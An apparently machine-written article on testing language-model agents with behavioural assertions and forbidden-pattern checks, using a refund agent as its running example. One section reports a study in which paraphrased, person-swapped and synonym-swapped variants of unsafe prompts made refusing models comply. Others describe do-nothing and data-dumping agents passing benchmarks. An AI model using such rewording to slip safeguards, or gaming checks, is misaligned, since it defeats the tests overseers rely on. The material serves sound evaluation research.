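# Behavioural assertions and forbidden-pattern checks for language-model agents: what they catch and what they miss

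## What a behavioural assertion is and what it can verify

A behavioural assertion is a checkable statement of what a program must do or say in a given situation. A forbidden-pattern check is a rule that fails any run containing a prohibited text, action or order of actions. Teams that build language-model agents use both to decide whether an agent is fit to release. Both come from ordinary software testing, which was easier because a programmer had written the behaviour down as code.

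A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a program around such a model that lets it act as well as write. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the program makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools or the program reaches a limit on steps. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and "workflow" for those in which code fixes the path in advance. A tester can read the order of a workflow's steps in its code, but has to run an agent to find out what order it takes.

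### Why a fixed expected output fails

The simplest software test compares the output for a given input with a recorded answer. This doesn't suit an agent, which may correctly report an $80 refund as "I've refunded your order" or "Your $80 is on its way". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that many replies are acceptable, and which ones depends on context, phrasing and who is asking. An assertion therefore has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real failures.

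When a task has many right answers, a test can assert a property that they all share. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives an example that doesn't involve a language model. A function must divide a demand of 1,300 kilowatts between two sites with capacities of 1,000 and 500 kilowatts. Many splits are correct, so the test checks only that the parts add up to the demand and that neither site exceeds its capacity.

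Overly strict matching can give a capable agent a low score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A researcher then found graders that rejected "96.12" when the reference answer was "96.124991…", along with ambiguous tasks and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive program for running the model, the score rose to 95%. Because several things changed at once, the increase does not measure the effect of strict matching alone.

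Testing only the code around the model misses faults in the model's own choices. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Andrew Donheiser, 2026), on Red Hat's developer site, describes an update after which an agent runs a web search whenever someone types "Hello". Every unit test passes, because the fault is in the model's choice of tool and unit tests of agents usually replace the model with canned replies. A behavioural test sends "Hello" to the live agent and asserts that it called no tool.

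### Contracts, and what changes when the component is a model

The assertions discussed here express a contract, which states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee in return. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension over 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. In software, the client's side becomes a precondition, which the caller must satisfy before calling a routine, and the courier's side becomes a postcondition, which the routine must satisfy by the time it finishes. Meyer adds the invariant, a condition on a whole class of objects. It must hold once an object is created and after each public routine finishes, though it may lapse while a routine is running.

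Under this scheme, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. The scheme also has a rule against hidden clauses, which means nobody may demand more of a party than the contract states. People who write agent tests can easily break this rule. Anthropic cites tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the agent was told to write a script but not where to save it, while the tests looked for the script at one particular path.

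Preconditions work differently when the component is an agent. In Meyer's scheme, a routine has no obligation to a caller who breaks its precondition, just as a courier has no obligation to a client who hands over an oversized parcel. A public-facing agent must still behave correctly when a request breaks the precondition, because anyone can type anything into it, and these requests are the ones worth testing. Song therefore treats preconditions as the evidence that the agent must have and the authority that the caller must hold. If a required item is missing, the only compliant outcomes are to withhold the action or to pass the case to a person, naming what is missing. Postconditions become a class of acceptable outcomes, and invariants become prohibitions. Song's paper contains no measurements of a live model, so it is useful here for its vocabulary.

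The second change is that there is no code to read. A reviewer can go through a routine line by line and argue that it meets its postcondition, but an agent's behaviour comes from a trained model and a prompt. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes prompts as instructions with no formal semantics and no means of enforcement. Writing "never refund after 30 days" in the prompt makes late refunds less likely, but a team has to run the agent to find out whether they still happen.

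### The refund agent

Take a shop whose customer-service agent handles refunds. It has four tools: `find_order`, `verify_identity`, `issue_refund` and `hand_to_person`. Its contract has five clauses:

1. Verify the customer's identity before any refund.
2. Refund only within 30 days of delivery.
3. Pass refunds over $200 to a person.
4. Never reveal another customer's data.
5. Always tell the customer the outcome.

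The last clause is a postcondition and the ban on revealing data is an invariant. The other three are harder to classify because they are promises to the customer about how the agent will behave, but can also be read as preconditions of the tool `issue_refund`. The agent calls that tool, so by Meyer's rule a refund to an unverified stranger is the agent's fault, even if the tool did exactly what the call requested.

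Checking any of this requires a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. *Soteria* (2026), a system that combines formal verification with enforcement while the agent runs, writes the tool calls in a trace as a list of triples:

σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

where each a is a tool, x its arguments and r the result. Rules then become logical formulas over the list. The example in *Soteria* requires that every cancellation of a reservation come after a lookup of the same reservation, and the shop's identity clause has the same shape. Here is one assertion and one forbidden-pattern check for the refund agent:

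```
ASSERTION
Situation:  Ana's $80 order arrived 12 days ago. She gives correct
            identity details and asks for her money back.
Must hold:  the refund ledger shows exactly one new refund, of $80,
            for Ana's order; and the agent's last message tells Ana
            that it has made the refund.
```

FORBIDDEN PATTERN
Fail if:    the trace contains issue_refund(order) with no earlier
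            successful verify_identity(owner of that order).
```

The assertion applies to one situation, while the forbidden pattern applies to every run in the suite, whatever the customer wanted. But an agent that never refunds anybody will never trigger the forbidden pattern, so checking for the pattern is not enough by itself.

In software testing, the oracle is whatever decides whether a check holds. It may be code, a comparison of end states, a person or another model. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect as a bottleneck, because without an automatic oracle a human has to judge. Ana's assertion needs two oracles. Code can compare the ledger, which matters because an agent can announce a refund that it never made. The message is harder to check. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*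 (2026) examines a benchmark that combines the same two kinds of evidence. The benchmark compares the final database with the one that a reference series of tool calls would produce, and it searches the agent's replies for required strings. The database comparison works in any language, but a search for the word "refund" would fail an agent that correctly answered Ana in Spanish.

An oracle can wrongly pass a run that breaks the contract (a false pass) or wrongly fail a run that keeps it (a false alarm). Suppose the agent looks up Ana's record, copies her date of birth from it and submits it to `verify_identity`. The call succeeds and the calls are in the right order, so the run passes, even though the person in the chat hasn't proved they are Ana. A false alarm occurs if Ana has already proved her identity by logging in to the shop's app, and the agent sees this and skips `verify_identity`.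 The forbidden-pattern check then fails the run because the call is missing.

Even a carefully written assertion can pass faulty behaviour or fail correct behaviour. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* relays an argument by the tester Doug Hoffman that nobody can fully specify the state of a system before and after a test. For example, a program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 still passes a test that checks only the sum. A test that gives a printer one minute to finish will fail it even if it was correctly waiting for a colleague's long document to print first.

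Whether a verdict counts as either error sometimes depends on whose contract applies. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the traveller a better result. Anthropic counts this as a good solution that the test did not allow for. The failure is a false alarm if the contract is the policy as written, but an airline that meant to close the loophole might call the verdict correct and the policy badly drafted.

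The assertions so far belong to tests, which a team runs before release on invented customers. Whoever wrote Ana's test chose her delivery date, and so knew the right answer in advance. A runtime check applies an assertion to live output before the program acts on it, when nobody has worked out the right answer beforehand. The identity rule suits both uses, since the program can hold back an `issue_refund` call until it finds the earlier verification. The ledger comparison can't block a wrong refund, because the refund appears in the ledger only after the money has gone.

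### Three kinds of test from CheckList

A single situation like Ana's is easy to write but covers little. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called CheckList for producing many such cases. It predates language-model agents, and its main example was software that labels text as positive, neutral or negative, but it is still useful. CheckList divides tests into three types. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers, all aimed at one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks that the result stays the same. A directional expectation test changes the input and checks that the result moves in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

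| Type | Example from CheckList | Failure rate, one commercial model | Counterpart for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Negated praise, such as "I didn't love the food", is negative | 76.4% | Verified customer, $80 order, 12 days: refund |
| Invariance | Swapping one place name for another leaves the label alone | 20.8% | A different name or a typing error: same decision |
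| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame." to a message does not make it more positive | 34.6% | Delivery moves from 12 to 45 days ago: no refund |

Ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed faults of this kind. RoBERTa, one of the models Ribeiro and colleagues tested, was right on 94.8% of a standard sentiment dataset but failed 30.2% of cases in which neutral words separated the negation from the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

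Invariance and directional tests are practical because the test author needs to know only how two answers should relate, not which answer is right. For the same reason, they can pass an agent whose answers are wrong. An agent that refuses every refund gives the same decision whatever the customer's name and gives no refund at 45 days, so it passes both the invariance and directional tests in the table. Only the minimum functionality test catches it. Tests of an agent should also compare decisions rather than wordings, and some differences between two runs will be random variation.

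### What a failure proves and what a pass leaves open

If the agent refunds an order that arrived 41 days ago, it has broken the 30-day clause, however many other refunds it handles correctly. If it refuses to refund an order that arrived 45 days ago, the test passes, but the team has learned only about that order. They still don't know what the agent would do if the parcel came in two deliveries or the customer insisted that the courier's date was wrong. The agent may also have quoted another customer's address in its refusal, which a test that checks only the ledger would miss.

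Dijkstra argued in *Structured programming* (1969) that a program has far too many possible inputs for sampling to establish that it is correct, so testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". With agents, there is also a gap between the contract and what the business needs. Song concedes that an agent can pass every stage of testing and still fail in a way the contract does not cover.

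A failure refutes the contract only if the oracle was right, so a person should read the trace before anyone changes the agent. The contract must also be absolute. Bhardwaj defines compliance probabilistically: the contract holds with probability at least p, deviations stay within a tolerance δ, and the agent recovers within k steps. Such a contract is judged by the rate of lapses, so a single lapse does not refute it. This seems reasonable for rules about tone of voice but is much harder to accept for a rule against paying strangers, and Bhardwaj's scheme does separate hard constraints from soft ones.

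Dijkstra proposed proving a program correct from its text instead of testing samples of its behaviour. The model has no such text, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do with an order on day 31. Reviewers can still check the ordinary code around the model by reading it. If `issue_refund` itself rejects any amount over $200, a reviewer can confirm that limit from the function's code.

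## Deriving assertions from a written contract

Someone has to turn the refund agent's five-line contract into tests. Other teams may have only a prompt, its edit history, and some outputs to start from. Researchers have built tools that draft assertions from each of these.

### Assertions from edits to a prompt

Developers often add a line to a prompt because the model has just done something wrong. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats each edit as evidence of a requirement. It examines 19 pipelines from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building software on language models. A pipeline here is a program that fills in a prompt template, sends it to a model and uses the reply. Each had three to 11 saved versions of its prompt. About 35% of the categories assigned to the edits were structural, such as a required output format. The other 65% concerned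 content, such as what to mention, what to leave out and what tone to use.

For every edit to the prompt, the tool SPADE has GPT-4 list possible criteria in plain words, then write Python functions to check them. A function can inspect the output directly or send a model a yes-or-no question. SPADE uses the whole edit history because developers sometimes delete an instruction to save money while still expecting the behaviour. For example, if the shop once told its refund agent never to promise a date for the money to arrive, then cut that line to shorten the prompt, the rule would remain only in the history.

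Some of the generated functions don't test what the rule means. For "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote code that searched replies for phrases such as "unrelated", which off-topic replies rarely contain. This treats a matter of judgement as something fixed code can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) measured how often models make this mistake. In one set of rules for an agent, four models each wrongly labelled between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgement as checkable by code. These percentages are rough, because there were only 24 such conditions and a model supplied the reference labels. Still, a person should confirm that code can check a condition before relying on it.

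SPADE also drafts too many functions, including 106 for a pipeline that suggests outfits. An output passes a set of assertions only if it passes every one of them, so false alarms accumulate as the set grows. Shankar and colleagues judge a set by two ratios:

coverage = bad outputs that the set fails ÷ all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that the set fails ÷ all good outputs

The first attempt for the outfit pipeline was a simple filter that kept any assertion with a false failure rate of at most 25%. This left 67 assertions, which together failed 88% of the good outputs. SPADE instead searches for a small set of assertions that together have at least 60% coverage and at most 25% false failures. One version also penalises a set for leaving out an assertion that might catch a fault the others would miss. That version kept 40 assertions and cut the false failure rate to 22%,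 but coverage fell from 97% to 62%.

Across nine pipelines with about 75 labelled outputs each, this version of SPADE selected 14% fewer assertions than the simple filter and had a 21% lower false failure rate. The evaluation used the same outputs that SPADE used to choose the assertions, so results on new outputs could be worse.

### Assertions from the prompt as it stands

*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from the text of prompts without using their histories. It covers 2,087 developer-written prompts from a public LangChain collection, with 12,623 criteria in total, or about six per prompt. GPT-4o drafted a list of criteria for each prompt, looked for explicit instructions it had missed, and then removed criteria that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check.

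The later passes improved the lists. When the researchers reviewed a sample of first drafts, they found an average of 1.35 missing criteria per prompt. In a sample of 200 finished lists, they added fewer than 0.02 criteria per list on average and removed fewer than 0.2. In one of their examples, a prompt asks for at most five highlights from a financial table. They accept "no more than five highlights" as a criterion, but reject "specific and not overly broad" because it is vague and correct spelling because it isn't particular to the task.

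Vir and colleagues then scored models by how closely their criteria matched the finished lists in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.68 in a single pass, while two much smaller models scored 0.82 after training on lists from the same three-pass process. A small model can therefore learn to reproduce the process with less compute, but these scores don't measure whether developers would agree with the criteria. Vir and colleagues concede that developers would ideally help write the criteria for each prompt.

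A list of criteria still needs test inputs. To generate them, *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) first extracts from a prompt a description of valid inputs and a list of rules that every output must satisfy. These correspond roughly to Meyer's preconditions and postconditions. A model then writes the inverse of each rule and generates test inputs for both the rule and its inverse, recording which rule each test came from.

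The inverse of a rule helps find inputs that tempt the model to break the original rule. One prompt in the study asks for a word's part of speech and allows only a single tag in reply. An inverse rule leads to a test on the word "play", which might draw out more than one tag because it can be a noun or a verb. For the refund agent, the inverse of clause 2 would be "refund orders after 30 days". It might suggest a test in which the agent should still refuse a refund to a customer whose parcel arrived 31 days ago and who spent the last week in hospital.

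In a test with 22 prompts, PromptPex's tests produced more rule-breaking outputs on each of four models than tests the same generator wrote without extracted rules. Tests from inverse rules also produced more on each model than tests from the rules themselves. On average, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Some of the others addressed questions the prompt left open, such as whether a news article could belong to two categories.

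PromptPex has two limits that matter for an agent. It doesn't handle multi-turn conversations, and its model judge receives the prompt and the output but not the input. Sharma and colleagues say that it checks compliance, not correctness. It could confirm that the reply is one of the permitted tags, but not that the tag is right for the word. A judge with the same restriction couldn't enforce the shop's 30-day limit, because it wouldn't have the delivery date.

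Prompts are also incomplete. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested requirements that the prompt left unstated and found that models met them with more than 98% accuracy in 41.1% of cases. A developer may therefore see the right behaviour and never write down the requirement. But when the model changed, performance on unstated requirements fell almost twice as much as on stated ones. A tool that derives assertions only from the prompt cannot generate tests for that loss.

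*AdaT²* (2026) looks for the missing rules in traces. A model reads an agent's past conversations and writes down each general combination of a condition and a behaviour that it finds in the replies. The method assumes that the agent follows its policy in most conversations, so it takes what the agent said as what the agent should say. This can recover rules that nobody recorded, but it can also turn a consistent fault into a rule, such as when the refund agent always wrongly counts its 30 days from dispatch.

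### People revise their criteria as they grade

Developers who write the criteria by hand face a different difficulty, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) observed while testing EvalGen. This tool suggests criteria from a prompt and drafts several possible assertions for each. While the drafts run, the user grades outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then picks the draft that agrees best with the grades.

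The researchers recruited nine practitioners through Twitter, all with experience building products on language models. For each of 100 tweets, a prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, excluding hashtags, and describe each in one sentence. Participants could change the prompt, and three did. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of assertions while thinking aloud, and then had a short interview. Six started by asking for suggested criteria, one started by writing a criterion, and two graded some outputs before looking at any criteria.

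Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Sometimes participants added a criterion after seeing a new sort of bad output, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing one. Two people at first failed any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about hashtags. One didn't want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same assertion, a search for the hashtag character, which suited only the second.

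Five of the nine participants showed each form of drift. This was a small study of experienced developers, and 40 minutes is too short to learn whether their criteria would have settled. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. But the participants were working on somebody else's task, with no customers and no policy to consult. A shop's criterion for applying its 30-day limit should drift less than its criterion for a clear explanation.

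A list of assertions fixed before anyone has read outputs will be incomplete. Once testers read outputs, the assertions can drift in two ways that call for different responses. If a tester notices the refund agent promising that money will arrive tomorrow, the contract probably needs a new clause. If the tester relaxes "always tell the customer the outcome" to "usually" because the agent often fails to do so, the tester has changed the test to accept a fault, and that change should require approval from whoever owns the contract.

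Some evidence suggests that assertions improve when people choose the criteria. The EvalGen paper compares its tool with SPADE on two pipelines, with the researchers choosing EvalGen's criteria. For product descriptions, four EvalGen assertions caught 73% of bad outputs and nine SPADE assertions caught 49%, both with a false failure rate of 39%. For summaries of medical calls, both tools caught 33%, but EvalGen used three assertions and SPADE used five. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) extends the idea with Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from outputs and combines them into rules meant to account for every input.

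### How much of a published specification can be tested

The developers of the largest models publish documents about how their models behave, so an outsider can try to derive tests from those documents. *SpecEval* (2025) uses one model to write prompts for each statement in a developer's specification and another to judge the replies. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEST, a method in which people make the main decisions, and counts how many claims remained after each one.

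The study used the system cards (published safety reports) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and covered only self-harm, violent content and bias. Software extracted 178 candidate statements, and three researchers judged that 56 of them were claims about the model.

| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety claims identified | 56 |
| Testable by prompting the model | 29 |
| Testable, and exercised by at least one benchmark prompt | 17 |
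| Testable, with refusal as a valid test | 11 |
| Refusal is a valid test, and a benchmark prompt exercises the claim | 9 |
| Of those nine, contradicted by a confirmed counterexample | 6 |

Of the 27 claims that prompting couldn't test, 18 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders couldn't repeat. Six described one component, such as a safety filter, in isolation. No prompt could objectively settle the other three.

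The researchers selected 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. They used a prompt to test a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that it exercised the behaviour in question, so a prompt about violence did not automatically test every claim about violence. They decided separately whether refusal was the right thing to look for. One system card, for example, says that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a model that complies with such a request does not contradict the claim.

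Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 93. LEST then generated 1,836 variants by swapping in synonyms, adding or removing modifiers, changing between first and third person, paraphrasing, or replacing one identity group with another. Three automatic classifiers voted on each reply and flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original prompt appeared to comply with a variant.

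Three researchers reviewed all 312 cases that the classifiers had flagged as failures. They judged that only 88 of the variants clearly kept the original prompt's harmful intent, and that the model had complied in 19 cases. Those 19 cases came from 11 of the 167 eligible pairs of a model and an original prompt, yet they contradicted six of the nine covered claims, because one prompt can bear on several claims.

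Nobody reviewed the replies that the classifiers passed, so there may be more failures than these 19. The six contradicted claims are also open to argument. One claim, from a discussion of a question-answering benchmark for bias, is that Claude Opus 4.8 "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers mapped it to a request for racial slurs and counted a reply listing slurs as a counterexample. Anthropic could answer that the sentence described only results on that benchmark. The researchers also agreed only moderately about when refusal was a valid test (Fleiss' kappa was 0.457, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

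### The refund contract, clause by clause

The shop can settle such questions of meaning more easily because it can change its own contract. For each clause, the table gives one assertion and one question that the wording leaves open.

| Clause | Situation | Must hold | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify identity before any refund | A caller gives the wrong date of birth for Ana's account | The ledger shows no new refund | Does logging in to the app count as verification? |
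| 2. Refund only within 30 days of delivery | Ana's order arrived 31 days ago | The ledger shows no new refund | Which date counts if the order came in two parcels? |
| 3. Pass refunds over $200 to a person | Ana asks for $240 back on a recent order | The trace contains `hand_to_person` and no `issue_refund` | Do two refunds of $150 on one order count together? |
| 4. Never reveal another customer's data | Ana asks where Ben's order went | No message to Ana contains Ben's address | May the agent confirm that Ben has an order? |
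| 5. Always tell the customer the outcome | `issue_refund` returns an error | The last message tells Ana that the refund has not gone through | Is "a colleague will look at this" an outcome? |

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, looks for these gaps by asking whether a clause covers the situation, whether it settles the edge cases, whether it combines clearly with the other clauses, and whether it depends on something it never states. Cao applied these four questions to the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, and found 17 places where a competent agent could defend more than one action.

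The airline policy mentions a certificate as compensation for a delayed flight when a customer complains and wants to change or cancel the booking. Agents read the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld the certificate from customers who kept their bookings, but the benchmark's reference answer granted it. Three models passed the two affected tasks in only one of 24 attempts. *PolicyBank* (2026) also treats this wording as a mistake and says that the certificate should not depend on changing the booking. The agents' reading was reasonable, so their failures reflect the policy's wording more than their ability.

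Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on ambiguities like this. A later version of the benchmark changed those tasks but not the policy, and as a result required opposite actions in two tasks governed by the same clause. Cao recommends correcting the policy instead, since a clearer clause also prevents the ambiguity from affecting future tests.

A shop can look for ambiguous words by having two testers independently write tests for each clause. Suppose the contract allows refunds within 30 days of "delivery". Ana's order came in two parcels, on 1 June and 9 June, and she asks for a refund on 5 July. One tester counts 34 days from the first parcel and expects a refusal, while the other counts 26 days from the second and expects a refund. Both readings fit the clause, so the shop has to choose one and add the example to the contract. The contract should also say whether day 30 is included,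 and whether the days are counted up to Ana's request or the agent's payment.

"Outcome" needs examples for a different reason. Clauses 3 and 5 both apply when the agent hands Ana's $240 request to a person. One tester will accept "I've passed this to a colleague" as the outcome, while another will fail it because Ana still doesn't know whether she will get her money. The shop could define three acceptable outcomes: a refund with its amount, a refusal with its reason, or a handover with a date for the reply. The handover example settles the disagreement, and the other two prevent vaguer messages from passing.

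A model can help find cases where two readings differ. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model two versions of a policy and asks for short scenarios that comply with one and violate the other. A tester can use a similar prompt with two readings of "delivery".

When a model judge has to resolve the ambiguity, the result depends on which model is judging. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification and reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42, mostly because they interpreted its principles differently. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) found a similar split in customer-support dialogues. On 36 cases in which the customer only hinted at an exception to a rule, models followed the rule's literal wording in 43%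 to 92% of their verdicts, depending on the model.

### Tracing assertions to clauses

Once the wording is settled, the team can check the contract and the tests against each other:

1. Split the contract into numbered statements that each make one demand. Clause 3 becomes 3a, "hand the request to a person", and 3b, "do not issue the refund yourself".
2. Write the number of the relevant statement beside every assertion and forbidden-pattern check.
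3. Show each check, without the contract, to a colleague who writes down the rule it seems to enforce. Compare that with the original statement. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a model for this step when it translates policies into code.
4. List the checks that have no statement. Delete each one or ask the contract's owner to add the missing clause.
5. List the statements that have no check, with the reason.
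6. Repeat this whenever the contract changes or somebody revises a criterion after reading outputs.

Step 4 reveals a fault in the running example. Ana's original assertion requires an $80 refund for an order that arrived 12 days ago, but none of the five clauses requires the agent to refund anything. Clause 2 only states when the agent may issue a refund. An agent that politely refused every request for $200 or less would still comply with the contract. The assertion therefore breaks Meyer's rule against hidden clauses, because it tests for a requirement that the shop never wrote down. The contract needs a sixth clause requiring the agent to issue a refund of $200 or less when a verified customer asks for one within the 30 days.

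For step 5, *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes an automatic measure of which requirements a set of tests covers. It calculates how predictable a test is to a model that has read the prompt, then directs more of the model's attention to one requirement and calculates it again. The requirement counts as covered unless the test becomes less predictable by more than a set tolerance. This could speed up a first pass through a long contract, but a test can concern a clause without being able to detect a breach. The test with Ana's 12-day order concerns the time limit, but an agent that applied no limit would still pass it, so clause 2 also needs the 31-day case.

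Moshood and colleagues keep "not covered" separate from "no counterexample observed", and the shop's list should do the same. Its first list of statements without checks might read:

- Clause 2, orders in several parcels: no check until the shop defines "delivery".
- Clause 4, data other than addresses: no check written yet.
- Clause 5, customers who leave the chat before a decision: no check, because the contract doesn't say whether the agent must email them.

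## Choosing the evidence and the judge for each assertion

The refund agent's assertions refer to the ledger, the tool calls and the messages to Ana. An oracle can catch a fault only if the evidence it receives shows the fault, so each assertion needs both suitable evidence and a suitable oracle.

### Four kinds of evidence

The final text is the message the customer reads. Structured output is data in a fixed format, such as a tool call's arguments or a record with separate fields for the decision and the amount. The trace records the whole run, and the end state is what remains in the shop's systems afterwards, including the refund ledger.

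| Evidence | Oracle | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final text | Code that searches for "$80" | A reply that omits the amount | "I can't refund your $80", which contains the same string |
| Final text | Model judge or person | A vague or confusing reply | A refund that the agent announced but never made |
| Structured output | Code that checks fields and limits | A missing amount, or $800 for an $80 order | A well-formed record of the wrong decision |
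| Trace | Code that checks calls, arguments and order | A refund before the identity check | A tool that reports success but changes nothing |
| Trace | Model judge or person | A reply that contradicts a tool result | The same silent tool failure, and anything the judge overlooks |
| End state | Code that compares it with the expected state | A wrong, missing or duplicate refund | The order of the steps, and what the agent told the customer |

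Checks on structured output are the easiest to write, but they may find few faults. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) tested AgentPex, a successor to PromptPex, on 424 customer-service traces from three older models. AgentPex extracts rules from an agent's prompt and has a model check traces against them. All three older models scored at least 98 out of 100 for using tool arguments that came from the conversation, but only 64 to 67 for following the rules on what to say. Most of the faults were in the agents' conduct, so a check on argument formats would miss them.

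### Trace assertions

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services write assertions about traces:

1. The agent's program records every turn, from the user's message to the agent's reply, using OpenTelemetry, a common framework for logging what software does. Each model call or tool call has its own entry, a span, with a name, start and end times, and details such as arguments. A shared conversation number links the turns.
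2. The tester writes the user's messages and runs the agent on them.
3. Helper code picks out the relevant spans.
4. An assertion compares those spans with the expected calls and arguments.
5. The release process runs the assertions after every change and stops if one fails.

In one test of an agent that helps drivers, a customer gives a name and a new phone number. The test asserts that the agent called `get_customer_information`, then asserts that it called `update_customer_information` with the new number. Neither assertion depends on the wording of the reply, so a tester can translate the customer's message and run the same test in another language.

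Those two assertions check that the calls are present. They would still pass if the agent changed the number before looking up the customer. The refund agent's identity clause needs a check on order, which takes a few more lines:

```
verified = set()
for call in tool_calls:              # in the order they happened
    if call.name == "verify_identity" and call.succeeded:
        verified.add(call.customer)
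    if call.name == "issue_refund":
        assert owner_of(call.order) in verified
```

Here `owner_of` looks up the order in the shop's test data, so a mistaken statement by the agent can't affect the result.

Some situations are hard to reach in a test because the model may steer the conversation elsewhere. For these, Kohl and colleagues use a mock, a stand-in that returns prewritten replies through the same interface as the real component. In one test, a mocked model greets the driver, requests the vehicle's status and the customer's record, and reports that everything is fine. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test asserts that it books an appointment for them. Tools can also be mocked. To test an agent that diagnoses cloud failures, the engineers can supply logs that point to a changed network rule and check whether the agent identifies the cause,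 without breaking a real system.

A test that mocks the model doesn't check the model's own choices, so it would miss the behaviour of the agent that searched the web whenever someone typed "Hello". A test that scripts `verify_identity` and then `issue_refund` would pass even if the real model always issued the refund first. If the test scripts only the opening steps, the real model makes the later choices, but the test doesn't show whether that model would ever have reached the same point. Kohl and colleagues report that testing was easier and diagnosis faster when they used these methods, but acknowledge that they have no quantitative comparison with teams that work without them.

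A trace assertion can also be too strict. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a post by two Google engineers, recommends strict assertions for simple tasks with one best solution, and outcome checks or a model judge for complex tasks, where an agent may take an unexpected but correct path. The contract seems a better guide to strictness than the task's complexity. Clause 1 fixes the sequence of verification and refund, however complex the conversation. No clause specifies whether the agent must look up the order before or after verifying the customer, so a test that required either sequence would raise false alarms.

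### End states, and the agent that does nothing

Comparing end states avoids this problem because any route to the right result passes. The best-known example is τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024. It combines the database comparison and text search described earlier. An agent serves a customer, played by a language model, under the written policy of a shop or airline. When the conversation ends, the benchmark records the database's state, resets the database, applies the task's reference calls and compares the two resulting states. The run passes only if the states match and the agent's replies contain all the text the task requires.

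In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench with an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model when τ-bench came out, passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

Some tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket, apply the rule and refuse. The database should therefore stay unchanged, and many of these tasks require no particular text, so an agent that does nothing passes. This is an empty pass, meaning a false pass earned by doing nothing relevant. Running the task again doesn't reveal the problem, because the agent does nothing and passes every time.

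Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that output all the data in the database. It passed 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of retail tasks, because a few tasks leave the database unchanged and require only that the output contain a short string, such as "4", which a dump of the data is bound to include. Model judges can also wrongly pass an agent. In WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A".

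Three of the shop's five original assertions have this weakness. The tests for a wrong date of birth and for an order that arrived 31 days ago require only that the ledger show no new refund. The privacy test requires only that no message contain Ben's address. An agent that crashed on startup would pass all three. Each test also needs to require the agent to do something. In the 31-day case, the trace should contain a successful `find_order` for Ana's order, and the last message should refuse the refund and give the time limit as the reason.

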